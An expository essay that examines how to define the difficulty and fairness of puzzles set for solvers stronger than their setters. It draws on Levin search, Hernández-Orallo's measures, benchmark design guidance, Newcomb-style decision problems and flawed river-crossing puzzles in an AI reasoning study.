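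An open problem's difficulty can't be measured in human hours, because no one has solved it yet. Mathematicians do forecast how long such problems will take, but an estimate of the time needed to settle whether a three-by-three magic square of squares exists would be a prediction about future mathematicians rather than a measurement of the problem.

### Counting the steps of a search

A definition based on computation doesn't need anyone to have solved the puzzle. It starts from a method that the mathematician Leonid Levin published in 1973 for solving any puzzle that has a verifier. Trying programs one after another doesn't work, because some of them never stop. Levin's search divides its time among all of them and favours the short ones:

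1. In phase 1, run every program of length one bit for one step.
2. In phase i, run every program of at most i bits. A program of length L gets 2^(i−L) steps, which must include the time for checking its answer.
3. Stop when an answer passes the check. Otherwise go on to the next phase.

In phase 30, a 5-bit program gets about 34 million steps, a 20-bit program gets 1,024, and a 30-bit program gets one. So a 20-bit method that needs 1,024 steps succeeds in phase 30 at the latest. Its *complexity* is its length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time, or 20 + 10 = 30. Adding one bit to the length raises the complexity as much as doubling the running time.

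The whole search takes fewer than 2³¹ steps, or about 2.1 billion, on a machine where no program is the beginning of a longer one. If you write a program by tossing a coin, the chance of producing a particular program of length L is 2^(−L), and on such a machine these chances can't add up to more than 1. Phase i therefore takes at most 2^i steps, and the phases up to 30 together take fewer than 2³¹. A computer that performs a billion steps per second would finish in about two seconds. If the method were 50 bits long and just as fast, the search would need phases up to 60 and could take 73 years.

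Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, turns this into a definition of difficulty: the logarithm of the number of steps needed to find an acceptable policy and verify it. A *policy* is the procedure an agent follows, and it is acceptable if its average score reaches a chosen threshold. In the most complete version of the definition, difficulty is the smallest value, over all acceptable policies, of

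L + log₂ S + log₂ B

where L is the policy's length in bits, S is the number of steps it runs on each trial, and B is the number of trials needed to confirm that it meets the threshold. For a puzzle with a reliable verifier, one trial is enough and B adds nothing. If the policy sometimes fails by chance, B can matter a lot. Suppose a 20-bit policy runs for 1,024 steps and succeeds 90% of the time. Confirming with 95% confidence that it beats a threshold of 80% takes about 35 trials by Hernández-Orallo's approximation, which brings the difficulty to about 35. If the threshold is 89%, it takes nearly 3,500 trials, and the difficulty is about 42.

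The threshold can also change which policy takes the least effort. Hernández-Orallo gives the example of a test that researchers have given dolphins and sea lions, in which the animal must choose whichever of two panels has fewer dots. The dots vary in size, so the darker panel doesn't always have more of them. A program can pass by counting the dots, but one that samples 100 random points on each panel and picks the lighter panel is right 87% of the time, or 75% with ten points. If the threshold is 80%, sampling 100 points is enough to pass, so the task doesn't require counting.

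### One division or all divisions

The dots also show why the difficulty of a task differs from the difficulty of one instance. Nearly every pair of panels is equally easy for a program that counts the dots, but a pair is hard for a program that samples points if the two panels are about equally dark. Computer scientists can compare instances by counting the steps a given program takes, but this doesn't give an instance a difficulty that is independent of the program.

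Hernández-Orallo argues that instance difficulty makes sense only relative to a task. If a test's only question were to divide 1,252 by 626, or to divide 6 by 3, the simplest policy would be to answer "2", so the two questions would be equally easy. The first is harder only when the task contains many divisions and the solver has to find a general method.

To define the difficulty of an instance, he first finds the policy for the whole task that needs the fewest resources at each threshold, starting with the most lenient. As the threshold rises, these policies need more resources and handle more instances. An instance's difficulty is the amount of resources needed by the least demanding of these policies that handles it. For example, when the task is to continue sequences of letters, a simple program that covers a few common patterns will get a reasonable share right, including "aaaaaaa".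 Continuing "aacaeag" takes a more general program, so that sequence is harder. A program written only for "aacaeag" doesn't count, because it isn't the least demanding policy for the whole task at any threshold.

Under this definition, an instance can be difficult because it is unlike the rest of its class. It may even have no defined difficulty, if none of the best policies for the task handles it. This is awkward for someone who sets a single unusual puzzle, because the puzzle's difficulty depends on which other puzzles the judge groups it with. Hernández-Orallo doesn't present any version of his definition as final.

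### What the solver already knows

A solver usually knows something already, and that knowledge can change which of two puzzles is harder. In the first puzzle, the solver sees H, H, L, B, B, C, N, O, F, the initials of the symbols of the first nine chemical elements, and must supply the next twenty letters. A solver that has never heard of the elements can do no better than try every string of twenty letters. Each letter takes 4.7 bits, so writing the answer takes 94. The second puzzle can be solved with an arithmetical rule that takes 20 bits to write down. For simplicity, every program runs for 1,024 steps, which adds 10 to each puzzle's difficulty. The element puzzle then has a difficulty of 104 and the arithmetical one 30. If the solver also has a table of the elements that it can refer to with a 6-bit instruction, the element puzzle drops to 16, while the other stays at 30.

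In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) used measures of this kind to build a test for solvers stronger than its setter. A language model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, invents a rule, such as "the first letter of the chemical symbol of each atomic element", and runs it to produce a sequence. The test then measures the sequence's difficulty using a small model, Qwen3-14B. The software searches for the hint with the lowest score that makes the small model continue the sequence correctly. A hint's score is based on how likely the model is to write it after seeing the sequence, so a hint with probability 1 in 1,024 counts as 10 bits. The software then adds the logarithm of the number of word fragments, or tokens, processed. If the model can continue a sequence such as 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 with no hint, the score is just the logarithm of the token count.

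The software also discards sequences with a rival continuation that is almost as simple. For example, after a, b, b, c, c, the next letter is "c" if the nth letter appears n times, but "d" if every letter after the first appears twice. Of 151 sequences, 51 passed all the checks. Twelve language models attempted these, and they succeeded less often on sequences that required more bits, with a rank correlation of −0.79. For the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the fitted success rate fell from two-thirds at 129 bits to one-third at 190, and the most complex sequence required 380. So a small model can certify puzzles that a much stronger one will probably fail, because the setter started from the answer.

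However, the number of bits doesn't measure the strong model's effort. At 129 bits, Levin's search would take up to about 10³⁹ steps, more than any computer could perform, yet GPT-5.6 Sol solved most sequences at that level. Presumably it had knowledge that the small model lacked, so it would have assigned high probability to hints that the small model rated improbable. Qwen3-8B, an even smaller model from the small model's family, could certify only 32 sequences and assigned more bits to many of them. The bit counts rank sequences fairly well, but a judge can't convert them into a time limit for a superintelligence.

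### Whether a puzzle has a difficulty of its own

Some test designers assume that all these measurements reflect an underlying fact. Bercovich (2026), in *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*, writes that there is "a true measure of difficulty" that designers are trying to estimate. The two families of measure tend to agree where both apply, which is some evidence for this view. In *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of 820 questions, the number of tokens that models use rises roughly exponentially with difficulty as fitted by item response theory. But the solvers were all language models, which resemble each other in training and design, so their agreement is weak evidence about a very different solver.

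Another objection to treating difficulty as a property of the puzzle alone is theoretical, because the length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. For any puzzle, somebody could build a machine on which a one-bit program prints the answer. The usual reply is the *invariance theorem*. Any general-purpose machine can run another's programs through an interpreter, so the lengths of the shortest programs on the two machines differ by no more than the length of an interpreter, whatever the puzzle. If the interpreters are 1,000 bits long, a method that takes 30 bits on one machine is still shorter on the other than a method that takes 5,000. But the order of a 30-bit method and a 50-bit one can change between machines, much as the two solvers differed over the chemical elements. For such puzzles the best reply is to choose the machine before the puzzle and report it with the result.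 Hernández-Orallo defends choosing language models because they contain much of what people know, although he accepts that his test favours English and Western culture.

Another objection is that nobody can calculate the length of the shortest program that produces a given answer, known as its *Kolmogorov complexity*. To confirm that a program is the shortest, a judge would have to rule out every shorter one, including those still running that may never stop. A measure that also counts running time removes this obstacle. To show that no program scores below 30 on such a measure, the judge only has to run each shorter program until its score reaches 30, which takes about a billion steps in all. For a score of 100, though, the search takes about 10³⁰ steps, or 40,000 years on a machine that performs 10¹⁸ per second, and a judge who finished it would also have found the solution.

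A weaker judge therefore can't use this method to find the exact difficulty of a puzzle it couldn't solve. A setter who planted the solution knows one way to solve the puzzle, and the work this takes is an upper limit on the difficulty. The solver may have a way that takes less work. To show that there isn't one, the judge usually needs an unproved assumption such as P ≠ NP, and even that is about whole classes of puzzles rather than individual ones.

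The program that just prints the answer, which made "solvable" nearly meaningless for a single instance, is also a problem for defining difficulty. Whether a three-by-three magic square of squares exists is a yes-or-no question, so a program a few bits long gives the right answer and the difficulty is close to zero. In 1986 Ker-I Ko, Pekka Orponen, Uwe Schöning and Osamu Watanabe proposed a measure called *instance complexity* that excludes such programs. It is the length of the shortest program that answers the instance correctly within a time limit and, for every other instance of the class, either answers correctly or says "don't know". A program that always prints "yes" is excluded if the right answer to some other instance is "no".

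A program that stores both the instance and its answer qualifies, so instance complexity can't exceed the length of the shortest such program. An instance is hard in this sense if no qualifying program is much shorter than that. Suppose the question is whether a particular 1,000-bit number is prime. Storing the number takes about 1,000 bits. If a general test for primes takes 500 bits and is fast enough, the instance complexity is at most about 500 bits, so the number isn't a hard instance. The magic square question takes only a sentence to state, so its instance complexity is low however long mathematicians take to settle it.

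For a single puzzle, it works better to require an answer that the verifier can check and that is too long to guess. A program that prints a six-digit combination needs 20 bits, and finding it among all programs of that length takes about as many tries as opening the safe by trial and error. Similarly, if the setter asks for a proof about the magic square and not just "yes" or "no", a program that prints the proof has to contain it, at least in compressed form. Levin's search then can't succeed with a trivial program.

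Manuel Blum's *speed-up theorem* of 1967 seems to undermine any definition that refers to the best possible program, because it shows that some problems have no fastest one. For one such problem, given any program that solves it, there is another whose running time is at most the logarithm of the first program's on all but finitely many inputs. If the first needs 2^1,000 steps on a large enough input, the second needs at most 1,000. The second can be improved on in the same way, and so on without end. Blum later proved that no general procedure can turn each program into a significantly faster one.

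Blum's theorem is about infinite classes of puzzles, and each faster program may still be slower on a finite number of inputs. Any single puzzle has a shortest running time, because running times are whole numbers. The sum of a program's length and the logarithm of its running time also has a minimum, because only finitely many programs have a sum below any given value. For puzzles that have a verifier and a solution, no program can beat Levin's search by more than a constant factor, so the endless improvement that Blum described can't happen. If a 20-bit program finds and checks a solution in some number of steps, Levin's search takes at most 2²¹ (about two million) times as many on every instance of the class. That factor is enormous in practice, and it doubles with every extra bit in the program. The theorem still means that for some yes-or-no tasks without a fast verifier, "the time that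 the best possible solver would need" isn't a well-defined function of the size of the input.

So a puzzle can have a definite difficulty without reference to any particular solver, but only after the judge chooses a machine, its starting knowledge, a task class and a threshold. Bercovich's "true measure" would require a single correct set of choices, which none of these definitions provides.

### Hard ideas, long chores and hidden limits

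Bercovich's guideline, published in April 2026, is more useful as advice on where difficulty should come from. Bercovich reviews tasks for Terminal Bench, a test of AI agents that work through a computer's command line, and argues that a task should be hard because of the problem, not its surroundings. Bercovich calls this difficulty conceptual, meaning that the agent has to work out an approach and then find out what is wrong when it fails. Requiring the agent to extract data from more images makes the task bigger but doesn't improve it.

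Levin's measure treats size similarly. Processing a thousand times as many images with the same method adds only about ten bits, however tedious it would be for a person. Waiting adds nothing in Hernández-Orallo's version, which doesn't count the time a program spends asleep. One of Bercovich's own tasks was to install Windows XP on a simulated computer. The installation took 30 to 60 minutes, and the agent mostly had to wait. The hard part was preparing an installation disk that contained the answer to every setup question, since a single missing answer would bring up a window and stop the process.

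The time a task takes a person doesn't reliably show how hard it is for a model. Bercovich notes that language models can read and cross-reference a million lines of records in seconds, which would take a person days. But GPT-5 sometimes opened a simple text editor and got stuck in it. The rules for the third version of Terminal Bench start from what is hard for a human expert and exclude any task that an average undergraduate could solve within a few days. Bercovich accepts this as a starting point, but recommends running several strong models and reading the records of their failures to find out whether a task was hard or unfair.

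Some failures have nothing to do with the problem. An agent may do the work correctly and lose the mark because it put a dollar sign in front of an amount, which Bercovich calls clerical difficulty. The task author's solution may also rely on information missing from the instructions. To detect this, Bercovich checks whether the solution includes steps to investigate the system before fixing it. If it goes straight to the repair, the author probably knew where the fault was and gave the agent no way to find out, leaving it to guess.

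Limits on time and memory are separate from conceptual difficulty. Bercovich considers them unfair if agents would normally expect more and the instructions don't mention the restriction. Tight limits also make results less reliable, because a task may be passable on one computer and impossible on a nearly identical one. A judge can check for undisclosed limits and missing information without being able to solve the puzzle, but comparing the conceptual difficulty of two unsolved puzzles is mostly guesswork.

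## Fairness as indifference to how the solver thinks

Hidden limits and missing information can defeat any solver, but a puzzle can also be unfair to a specific solver. Suppose a setter offers $10 to anyone who chooses X over Y because X comes before Y in the alphabet. Somebody who chooses X to get the money receives nothing. Decision theorists call this unfair because the payoff depends on how the agent reached its choice. In a *fair problem class*, payoffs depend only on what agents choose, or would choose, not on the algorithm behind the choice.

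A puzzle passes this test automatically if its verifier checks only the answer, so a weaker judge can confirm that it passes without knowing how a superintelligence thinks. But passing guarantees very little. The impossible magic square passes because every solver fails it. So does the puzzle whose checker accepts only the setter's own square. Decision theorists developed the definition for another purpose, to settle an argument about whether agents that do well in a certain problem deserve credit for it.

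### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box A, which contains $1,000, and an opaque box B. The agent may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only box B ("one-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor who is right 99% of the time put $1,000,000 in box B if she expected the agent to one-box, and nothing if she expected it to two-box. The agent can no longer change what is in box B.

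One-boxers find the million 99% of the time, so they average $990,000. Two-boxers always get the $1,000 and find the million 1% of the time, so they average $11,000. One-boxers would still average more with a much less accurate predictor. If she is right with probability q, one-boxers average q million dollars and two-boxers average (1 − q) million dollars plus $1,000, so one-boxers do better whenever q is above 50.05%.

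Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give a short case for each choice. If you one-box, box B almost certainly contains a million dollars, and if you two-box, it is almost certainly empty. But whether box B is full or empty, you get $1,000 more by taking both boxes.

People who accept the argument for one-boxing usually follow *evidential decision theory*, the view that you should do whatever you would be most pleased to learn you had done. People who follow *causal decision theory* think you should do whatever will have the best effects. Taking one box can't put money in it, so they take both. They accept that one-boxers end up richer, but deny that this makes one-boxing rational.

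### Whether the predictor rewards irrationality

Causal decision theorists see the million dollars in Newcomb's problem as a bribe for choosing irrationally. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, puts their complaint bluntly by saying that a superintelligence might as well pay people for believing that the sky is green. A large enough reward might make you want to hold that belief, but it wouldn't make the belief reasonable.

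Yudkowsky replies by classifying problems according to what determines their outcomes. In an *action-determined* problem, the way an agent decides affects the outcome only through the action it then takes. No agent can do better than a causal agent on these problems. In a *decision-determined* problem, the outcome may also depend on what sort of decision the agent makes, for example because somebody predicts it, but on nothing else about the agent. Newcomb's problem is decision-determined but not action-determined, because the predictor responds to the decision before the agent acts.

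Yudkowsky then imagines an agent called Gloria, who knows which payoff goes with each type of decision in any decision-determined problem and always makes the decision with the highest payoff. She one-boxes, and no other agent can systematically beat her. Yudkowsky argues that a causal agent who expects to meet such problems will wish to be like Gloria, though he doesn't go so far as to call her rational. A causal agent offered the chance to bind itself to one-boxing before the prediction would accept, because binding itself would cause the predictor to fill the box.

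One chapter of the book-length paper asks whether it is fair for outcomes to depend on decisions in this way. The objection is that people make decisions in order to act, so a predictor who responds to the decision itself adds an arbitrary side effect. Yudkowsky answers with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man stranded in the desert has no money with him, but he promises a passing driver $100 if she takes him home. Once he is home, a purely selfish causal agent has no reason to pay, and the driver is good at reading faces. The rescue would cost her $20 in food and petrol, and she is interested only in making $80, not in rewarding irrationality, so she drives off.

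Real people can read each other's intentions a little, so the dependence doesn't have to be perfect to matter. With a predictor who is right only 50.01% of the time, two-boxing is still better on average, but by $800 instead of $1,000. Yudkowsky concludes that causal decision theory gets the amounts slightly wrong even when it recommends the right choice. He adds that people may call a hypothetical puzzle unfair, but there is little use in objecting that real life is unfair.

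Seven years later, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, turned this into an informal definition, on which a dilemma is fair if the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in that dilemma. They contrast Newcomb's predictor with one who rewards exactly those agents that always pick the alphabetically first option. That predictor rewards agents for their decision procedure, which they can't be expected to have chosen. Newcomb's predictor rewards any agent that predictably takes one box, whatever its reason. If she instead scanned people's brains and punished those who followed causal decision theory, Yudkowsky and Soares would agree that this was unfair.

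They needed the definition because no theory can win everywhere, since somebody could always set a problem that punishes the users of a particular theory. But they proposed that one theory might match or beat all its rivals on fair problems, and put forward their own. Under their theory, an agent chooses as if it were fixing the output of every copy or accurate model of its decision procedure, including the predictor's model. They reported that they hadn't been able to construct an intuitively fair dilemma in which their theory lost.

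Schwarz, who came up with Maisy and her safe, refereed the paper for a philosophy journal and wasn't persuaded. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz objects that a causal theorist can accept the definition and still call Newcomb's problem unfair, because the payoff depends both on what the agent does and on what is already in box B, which the agent can't control. An evidential theorist would understand "depends" in another way. Schwarz grants that on one reading functional decision theory does better in many fair problems, but thinks that reading is tailored to the theory.

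Schwarz also questions the scoring. Of two people who face boxes with the same contents, the one who takes both always leaves with $1,000 more. One-boxers do better only if you count that they tend to face fuller boxes. Schwarz agrees that it makes sense to count this, but says the question is then which rule an engineer should build into an agent, and the answer depends on the agent's environment. If someone there punished agents for using functional decision theory, a wise engineer would choose a different rule.

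Schwarz seems right that the definition of fairness can't show which decision theory is correct, because people who disagree about the theory will also disagree about what the outcome depends on. But a puzzle-setter only needs to know whether the puzzle treats agents differently because of how they think. Newcomb's predictor doesn't, since two agents that one-box equally predictably get the same money, even if one follows a decision theory and the other just dislikes transparent boxes. This is true even if one-boxing is a mistake.

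### How simulating the predictor can cost a million dollars

Newcomb's predictor is usually much more capable than the person choosing. In April 2010 Gary Drescher, who writes on decision theory, proposed a version in which she is the weaker party, as a human judge would be with a superintelligence. It goes by the name *Agent Simulates Predictor*. The predictor can't run the agent's program, but she understands in general terms how it makes decisions and how much computing power it has. The agent follows *updateless decision theory*, a close relative of Yudkowsky's theory that also leads to one-boxing in the ordinary problem. It has enough computing power to simulate the predictor completely. The following then happens:

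1. The agent simulates the predictor and finds out how much she will put in box B. Call the amount X.
2. The agent now treats X as a settled fact. One-boxing would bring in X and two-boxing would bring in X + $1,000, so it decides to take both boxes.
3. The predictor knows that the agent can simulate her, and knows what it does with the result. She can follow the first two steps in outline without knowing X.
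4. She predicts two-boxing and leaves box B empty.
5. The agent's simulation correctly shows that X is zero. It takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000.

If the agent were too weak to simulate the predictor, it would treat her prediction as depending on its own choice and would one-box. She could work that out too, so the agent would get the million. She can predict the stronger agent despite Vingean uncertainty, because it has only two options and she can infer its choice from its goal and method.

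So extra computing power makes this agent $999,000 worse off, but only in combination with the agent's rule for using it. An equally powerful agent that predictably ignored the simulation and took one box would get the million.

Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory, thinks the problem captures something about real bargaining. He describes a game in which a human and an agent that can simulate the human each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets their own number in dollars. Otherwise neither gets anything. The human doesn't understand the agent in detail but has heard that it is a superb predictor, and so writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, because that is the most it can still get. If the human had known that the agent would write 5 whatever it foresaw, the human's best choice would have been 5 too.

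The 2015 post *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* makes the story precise by having both parties reason through formal proofs. One uses Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers. The other uses ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, which can prove that Peano arithmetic is sound.

Suppose the agent has ZFC but can only search proofs up to a certain length, while the predictor can search every proof in Peano arithmetic. The agent can quickly prove that it will one-box if and only if the predictor finds a proof that it will. It therefore knows that box B will be full if it one-boxes, so it one-boxes and collects the million.

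If the two systems are swapped, the agent can search every proof in Peano arithmetic, so it can trace each step of the predictor's limited search. If the trace ends with a full box, the agent can prove that taking both boxes pays $1,001,000, so it takes both. If the trace ends with an empty box, the best it can prove is that taking both pays $1,000, so it still takes both. ZFC has a short proof that the agent takes both boxes in either case. The predictor finds this proof and leaves the box empty, so the agent loses the million dollars because it has more computing power.

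But it has also lost the stronger axioms. A commenter on *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* observed that the agent no longer knows whether the predictor's system is consistent, so two-boxing is arguably right. Others thought that this gave the predictor an unfair advantage. Such a weak predictor also might not be reliable on a first meeting, because an agent that can simulate her could do the opposite of whatever she predicts. The agent would gain nothing by one-boxing an empty box, but it would make her prediction wrong.

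It is unclear whether the problem is fair. Suppose two agents both one-box, one by a simple fixed rule and the other after a calculation too long for the predictor to follow. In the formal version, the predictor leaves box B empty if she can't prove what the agent will do, so the agent with the simple rule gets a million dollars and the other gets nothing, although they made the same choice. That looks unfair by Yudkowsky and Soares's definition. But the problem wasn't designed to punish long calculations, and any predictor with limited resources will understand some agents better than others.

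Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that the problem becomes fair if the agent and the predictor meet repeatedly. Suppose the predictor is a *logical inductor*, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements it can't yet prove and learns from how earlier ones turned out. If an agent keeps one-boxing, the predictor will eventually learn to expect it, whatever the agent's program looks like, so only the agent's policy matters.

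*Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)*, a 2018 post, reports that *asymptotic decision theory*, which researchers built for repeated problems of this kind, solves Agent Simulates Predictor. A simpler learner fails because it occasionally tries a random action, and the predictor is too weak to foresee when. In those rounds two-boxing always earns more than one-boxing, so the learner two-boxes more and more often and ends up with $1,000 a round. A learner using asymptotic decision theory instead works out that the predictor would fill the box for an agent that always one-boxed, and copies that agent. This doesn't help with a puzzle that a solver meets only once, because the predictor has no record to learn from.

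### Attempts at a formal definition

The simplest formal definition treats a problem as a function from actions to payoffs, so two agents who do the same thing get the same result. A perfect predictor fits this definition, because one-boxing always pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing always pays $1,000. An imperfect predictor fits if the function gives the odds of each payoff for each action.

Parfit's hitchhiker doesn't fit as easily. If the driver leaves him in the desert, he never gets to choose whether to pay, and his fate depends on what he would have done at home. Definitions of fairness therefore usually mention policies, meaning what an agent would do in each situation it might face. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) defines a decision problem so that other parts of the world, called dependants, may respond to the agent only through a fixed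 function of its policy. An exact copy of the agent is therefore interchangeable with a stranger that always acts as the agent does.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) writes out such a function for Newcomb's problem. The agent one-boxes with probability p, and a predictor of accuracy α reads p and predicts one-boxing with probability

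p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)

With α = 0.99, this gives 0.99 for an agent that always one-boxes, 0.01 for one that never does, and 0.5 for one that tosses a coin. At the dollar amounts above, the coin-tosser would average $500,500. The researchers tested a learning agent at different levels of accuracy, and it consistently found the best policy.

Another approach is to write the whole problem as a "world program" that runs the agent's program. For Newcomb's problem, the world program runs the agent once to decide whether to fill box B, and again to see which boxes the agent takes. The problem is fair if the world program uses only the agent's outputs, but may be unfair if the world program also reads the agent's code or times how long the agent takes to answer.

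Vladimir Slepnev, who writes online as cousin_it, has defined three fair classes for updateless decision theory:

- *Extensive-form games* with a single player, which lay out every choice and chance event as a branching tree.
- Programs with a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that correctly answers Turing's question about which programs stop.
- Formulas of *provability logic*, which describes what a system of axioms can prove about its own proofs.

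Slepnev regards the three as basically equivalent. None of them contains ordinary programs with limited running time, and he hasn't been able to define a fair class that does. Agent Simulates Predictor doesn't translate into any of them. He considers it unfair in spirit, but leaves open whether a better class could include it. The omission is a problem here because an unlimited oracle removes the differences in computing power that separate a superintelligence from its judge.

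A definition of fairness based purely on behaviour still has to say which behaviour counts. Suppose the predictor fills box B for agents that sincerely approve of one-boxing, including those that then misread the instructions and take both boxes. This problem should count as unfair, because approval isn't a choice the agent makes in it. But many reasonable problems depend on what agents would do elsewhere. For example, you might cooperate with someone only if they would also refuse to cheat a third person. A definition that counts only "behaviour in that dilemma" is too narrow to allow this.

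If the definition lets a problem depend on an agent's choices in any other dilemma, it can still admit unfair problems. For example, one robot might cooperate only with blue-eyed agents, and a second only with agents that would cooperate with the first. The second robot responds only to choices, but it still favours blue-eyed agents because they have a reason to cooperate with the first. One proposed fix is that a fair problem may refer only to behaviour in other fair problems. That makes the definition circular, unless each problem may refer only to simpler problems. The proposer worried that this would exclude some interesting agents.

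### A problem to defeat any given agent

Even if everyone agreed on one of these definitions, a fair problem could still be hopeless for a particular agent. *Problematic Problems for TDT*, a 2012 post by drnickbone, shows this for timeless decision theory (TDT), which Yudkowsky proposed in 2010. The post begins with a plainly unfair problem, in which the predictor leaves box B empty for any agent that runs TDT and fills it for every other agent.

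Next, drnickbone removes the discrimination. Before the agent arrives, the predictor simulates a TDT agent facing the same problem, and she fills box B if the simulated agent one-boxes. A real TDT agent reasons that it will do whatever the simulation did, so it one-boxes and gets $1,000,000. Any other agent can work out that the simulation one-boxed, take both boxes and get $1,001,000. The predictor never examines the agent in front of her, and the agent's payoff depends only on which boxes it takes.

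The loss there is only $1,000, but another of drnickbone's problems is more costly. The predictor puts a million dollars in whichever of ten boxes a TDT agent is least likely to choose, or in the lowest-numbered one if several are tied. A TDT agent does best by choosing each box with equal probability. All ten boxes are then tied, so the money goes in box 1 and the agent has a 10% chance of finding it. Any other agent can follow this reasoning and take box 1. With a hundred boxes, the TDT agent's chance would be 1%.

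Commenters on *Problematic Problems for TDT* objected that the agents don't face the same problem, because every agent except the TDT agent knows it isn't the simulation. One commenter described a variation that avoids this. The predictor tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate a TDT agent or a causal agent, and fills box B if the simulated agent one-boxes. The box is full half the time. The causal agent takes both boxes and averages $501,000, while the TDT agent one-boxes and averages $500,000. If the TDT agent also took both, box B would always be empty and each agent would get $1,000. So the TDT agent makes its best possible choice and still earns less than the causal agent, which does not make its own best choice.

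The trick works against any decision theory. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* gives a version in which an agent may take one of two boxes, one plain and one shiny, and values the shiny box itself at $10. A predictor works out which box a follower of a chosen theory would take and puts $1,000 in the other. A follower who can't choose at random knows that whichever box they take will be empty, so they take the shiny one for its $10. Everyone else can predict this and take the plain box with the $1,000. Any agent that takes the plain box gets the same payoff, so the problem is fair by the simplest definition. But the follower of the targeted theory can never collect the $1,000, because if the theory led them to the plain box, the money would be in the shiny one.

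The predictor works out the agent's choice and makes that choice wrong, much as D makes H's verdict wrong in Turing's proof. Logicians have built such a problem in provability logic, where a problem can refer to what a given theory does on that same problem. Any agent that acts as the theory does gets the second-best outcome, while any agent that acts differently gets the best. So no theory expressible in that logic is best on every fair problem.

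Gloria can't get the highest payoff in a problem built against her either, although Yudkowsky described her as unbeatable. She was supposed to know the payoff for each decision and pick the highest. Such a problem gives the highest payoff to whatever she doesn't pick, so she can't both know the payoffs and pick the highest. Nobody can build an agent that fits her description for every problem of this type. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) makes the more general point that assuming an agent knows every relevant mathematical fact leads to contradictions if its environment can contain a description of the agent.

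"Fair to every agent" can therefore mean either that the same choice earns the same payoff whoever makes it, or that every agent could get the best payoff by choosing well. The shiny box problem is fair in the first sense but not the second. Even a superintelligence that understood the problem perfectly would get only $10 if the predictor had targeted its way of deciding.

Several people have tried to narrow the definition so that such problems count as unfair. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a game that punishes anyone who acts as a copy of Fiona, an agent that uses their theory, would act. They suggest comparing her score in this game with a causal agent's score in a game built against that agent. But they don't know a principled way to convert a problem aimed at one theory into an equivalent problem aimed at another.

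*Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* tries a similar idea called "regret-free". Roughly, a problem is regret-free if the agent wouldn't have done better by being deluded about which world it was in. This excludes the original problem with the shiny box but allows a version in which the predictor targets whoever is choosing, and every agent she can predict gets at most $10. The post rejects the idea as a general definition because regret-free problems can still be constructed to put other theories at a disadvantage. Defining fairness relative to each agent would avoid this, but then an ordinary game could count as unfair to a very simple agent because the agent was bad at it.

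Wei Dai doubts that a fair class of problems is worth looking for. He would rather find a decision theory that makes the best trade-offs across the problems that people and AI systems will face. Another participant replied that the search had already been productive, because one fair class had led to causal decision theory and another to Yudkowsky's decision theory. Wei Dai's proposal suits somebody designing an agent, but it is less useful for judging whether a single puzzle is rigged.

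A setter can rig a puzzle without being cleverer than the solver. If the solver is a computer program that always gives the same output for the same input, a setter with a copy can run it on the puzzle and design the checker to reject its answer, without understanding how the program works. A solver with a private source of random numbers could sometimes succeed, but if there were only two possible answers and the setter rejected the one the solver was more likely to give, it would succeed no more than half the time.

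A judge can guard against this by making sure the setter decides which answers count as correct without consulting the solver or a copy of it. This is compatible with the earlier requirement that somebody specify the solver before seeing the puzzle, as long as one person specifies the solver, another writes the puzzle, and neither looks at the other's work.

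## Tests that marked solvers down for faulty puzzles

A setter can also make a puzzle unfair by accident and then blame the solver for failing it. In 2025 and 2026, researchers found such faults in several well-known tests of AI systems, including a test that had seemed to show a basic limit on their ability to reason.

### Six pairs and a boat for three

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested *reasoning models*, language models that write out a long chain of working before they answer. They gave the models four kinds of puzzle and made each kind gradually larger, with 25 attempts at each puzzle. Accuracy eventually fell to zero on all four kinds. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

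One of the four was a river-crossing puzzle. Several actors, each with their own agent, have to cross a river in a small boat that can't travel empty. No actor may be with another actor's agent, on either bank or in the boat, unless their own agent is there too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed this puzzle with only three pairs, which takes 11 crossings. Yet it nearly always solved a five-disc Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between three pegs, which takes 31 moves.

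Within days, Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles were impossible. Whether a group can cross depends on k, the number of people the boat holds:

- If k is four or more, any number of pairs can cross.
- If k is two or three, at most 2k − 1 pairs can cross. That means three pairs in a boat for two, and five in a boat for three.

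A boat that holds four people always works because two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back. Everybody stays with their own agent, so nobody breaks the rule. Each round trip moves one more pair across, so moving 100 pairs this way takes 197 crossings.

The limit for smaller boats follows from the fact that when there are agents on both banks, each bank holds only complete pairs. Every actor is then with some agent, so their own agent must be there too. Suppose there are more than k pairs, so the agents can't all cross together.

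1. The first agents to get out on the right bank arrive in a single boatload, so there are at most k pairs on that bank.
2. Someone has to take the boat back. Only a complete pair can do so without breaking the rule, unless all the agents on the right return and the group is back where it started. That leaves at most k − 1 pairs on the right.
3. A boat for two or three has room for only one complete pair. From here, each crossing adds a pair and each return removes one, so the group makes no progress.
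4. The only way out is for all the agents still on the left to cross at once, and there can be at most k of them. The total is therefore at most (k − 1) + k = 2k − 1 pairs.

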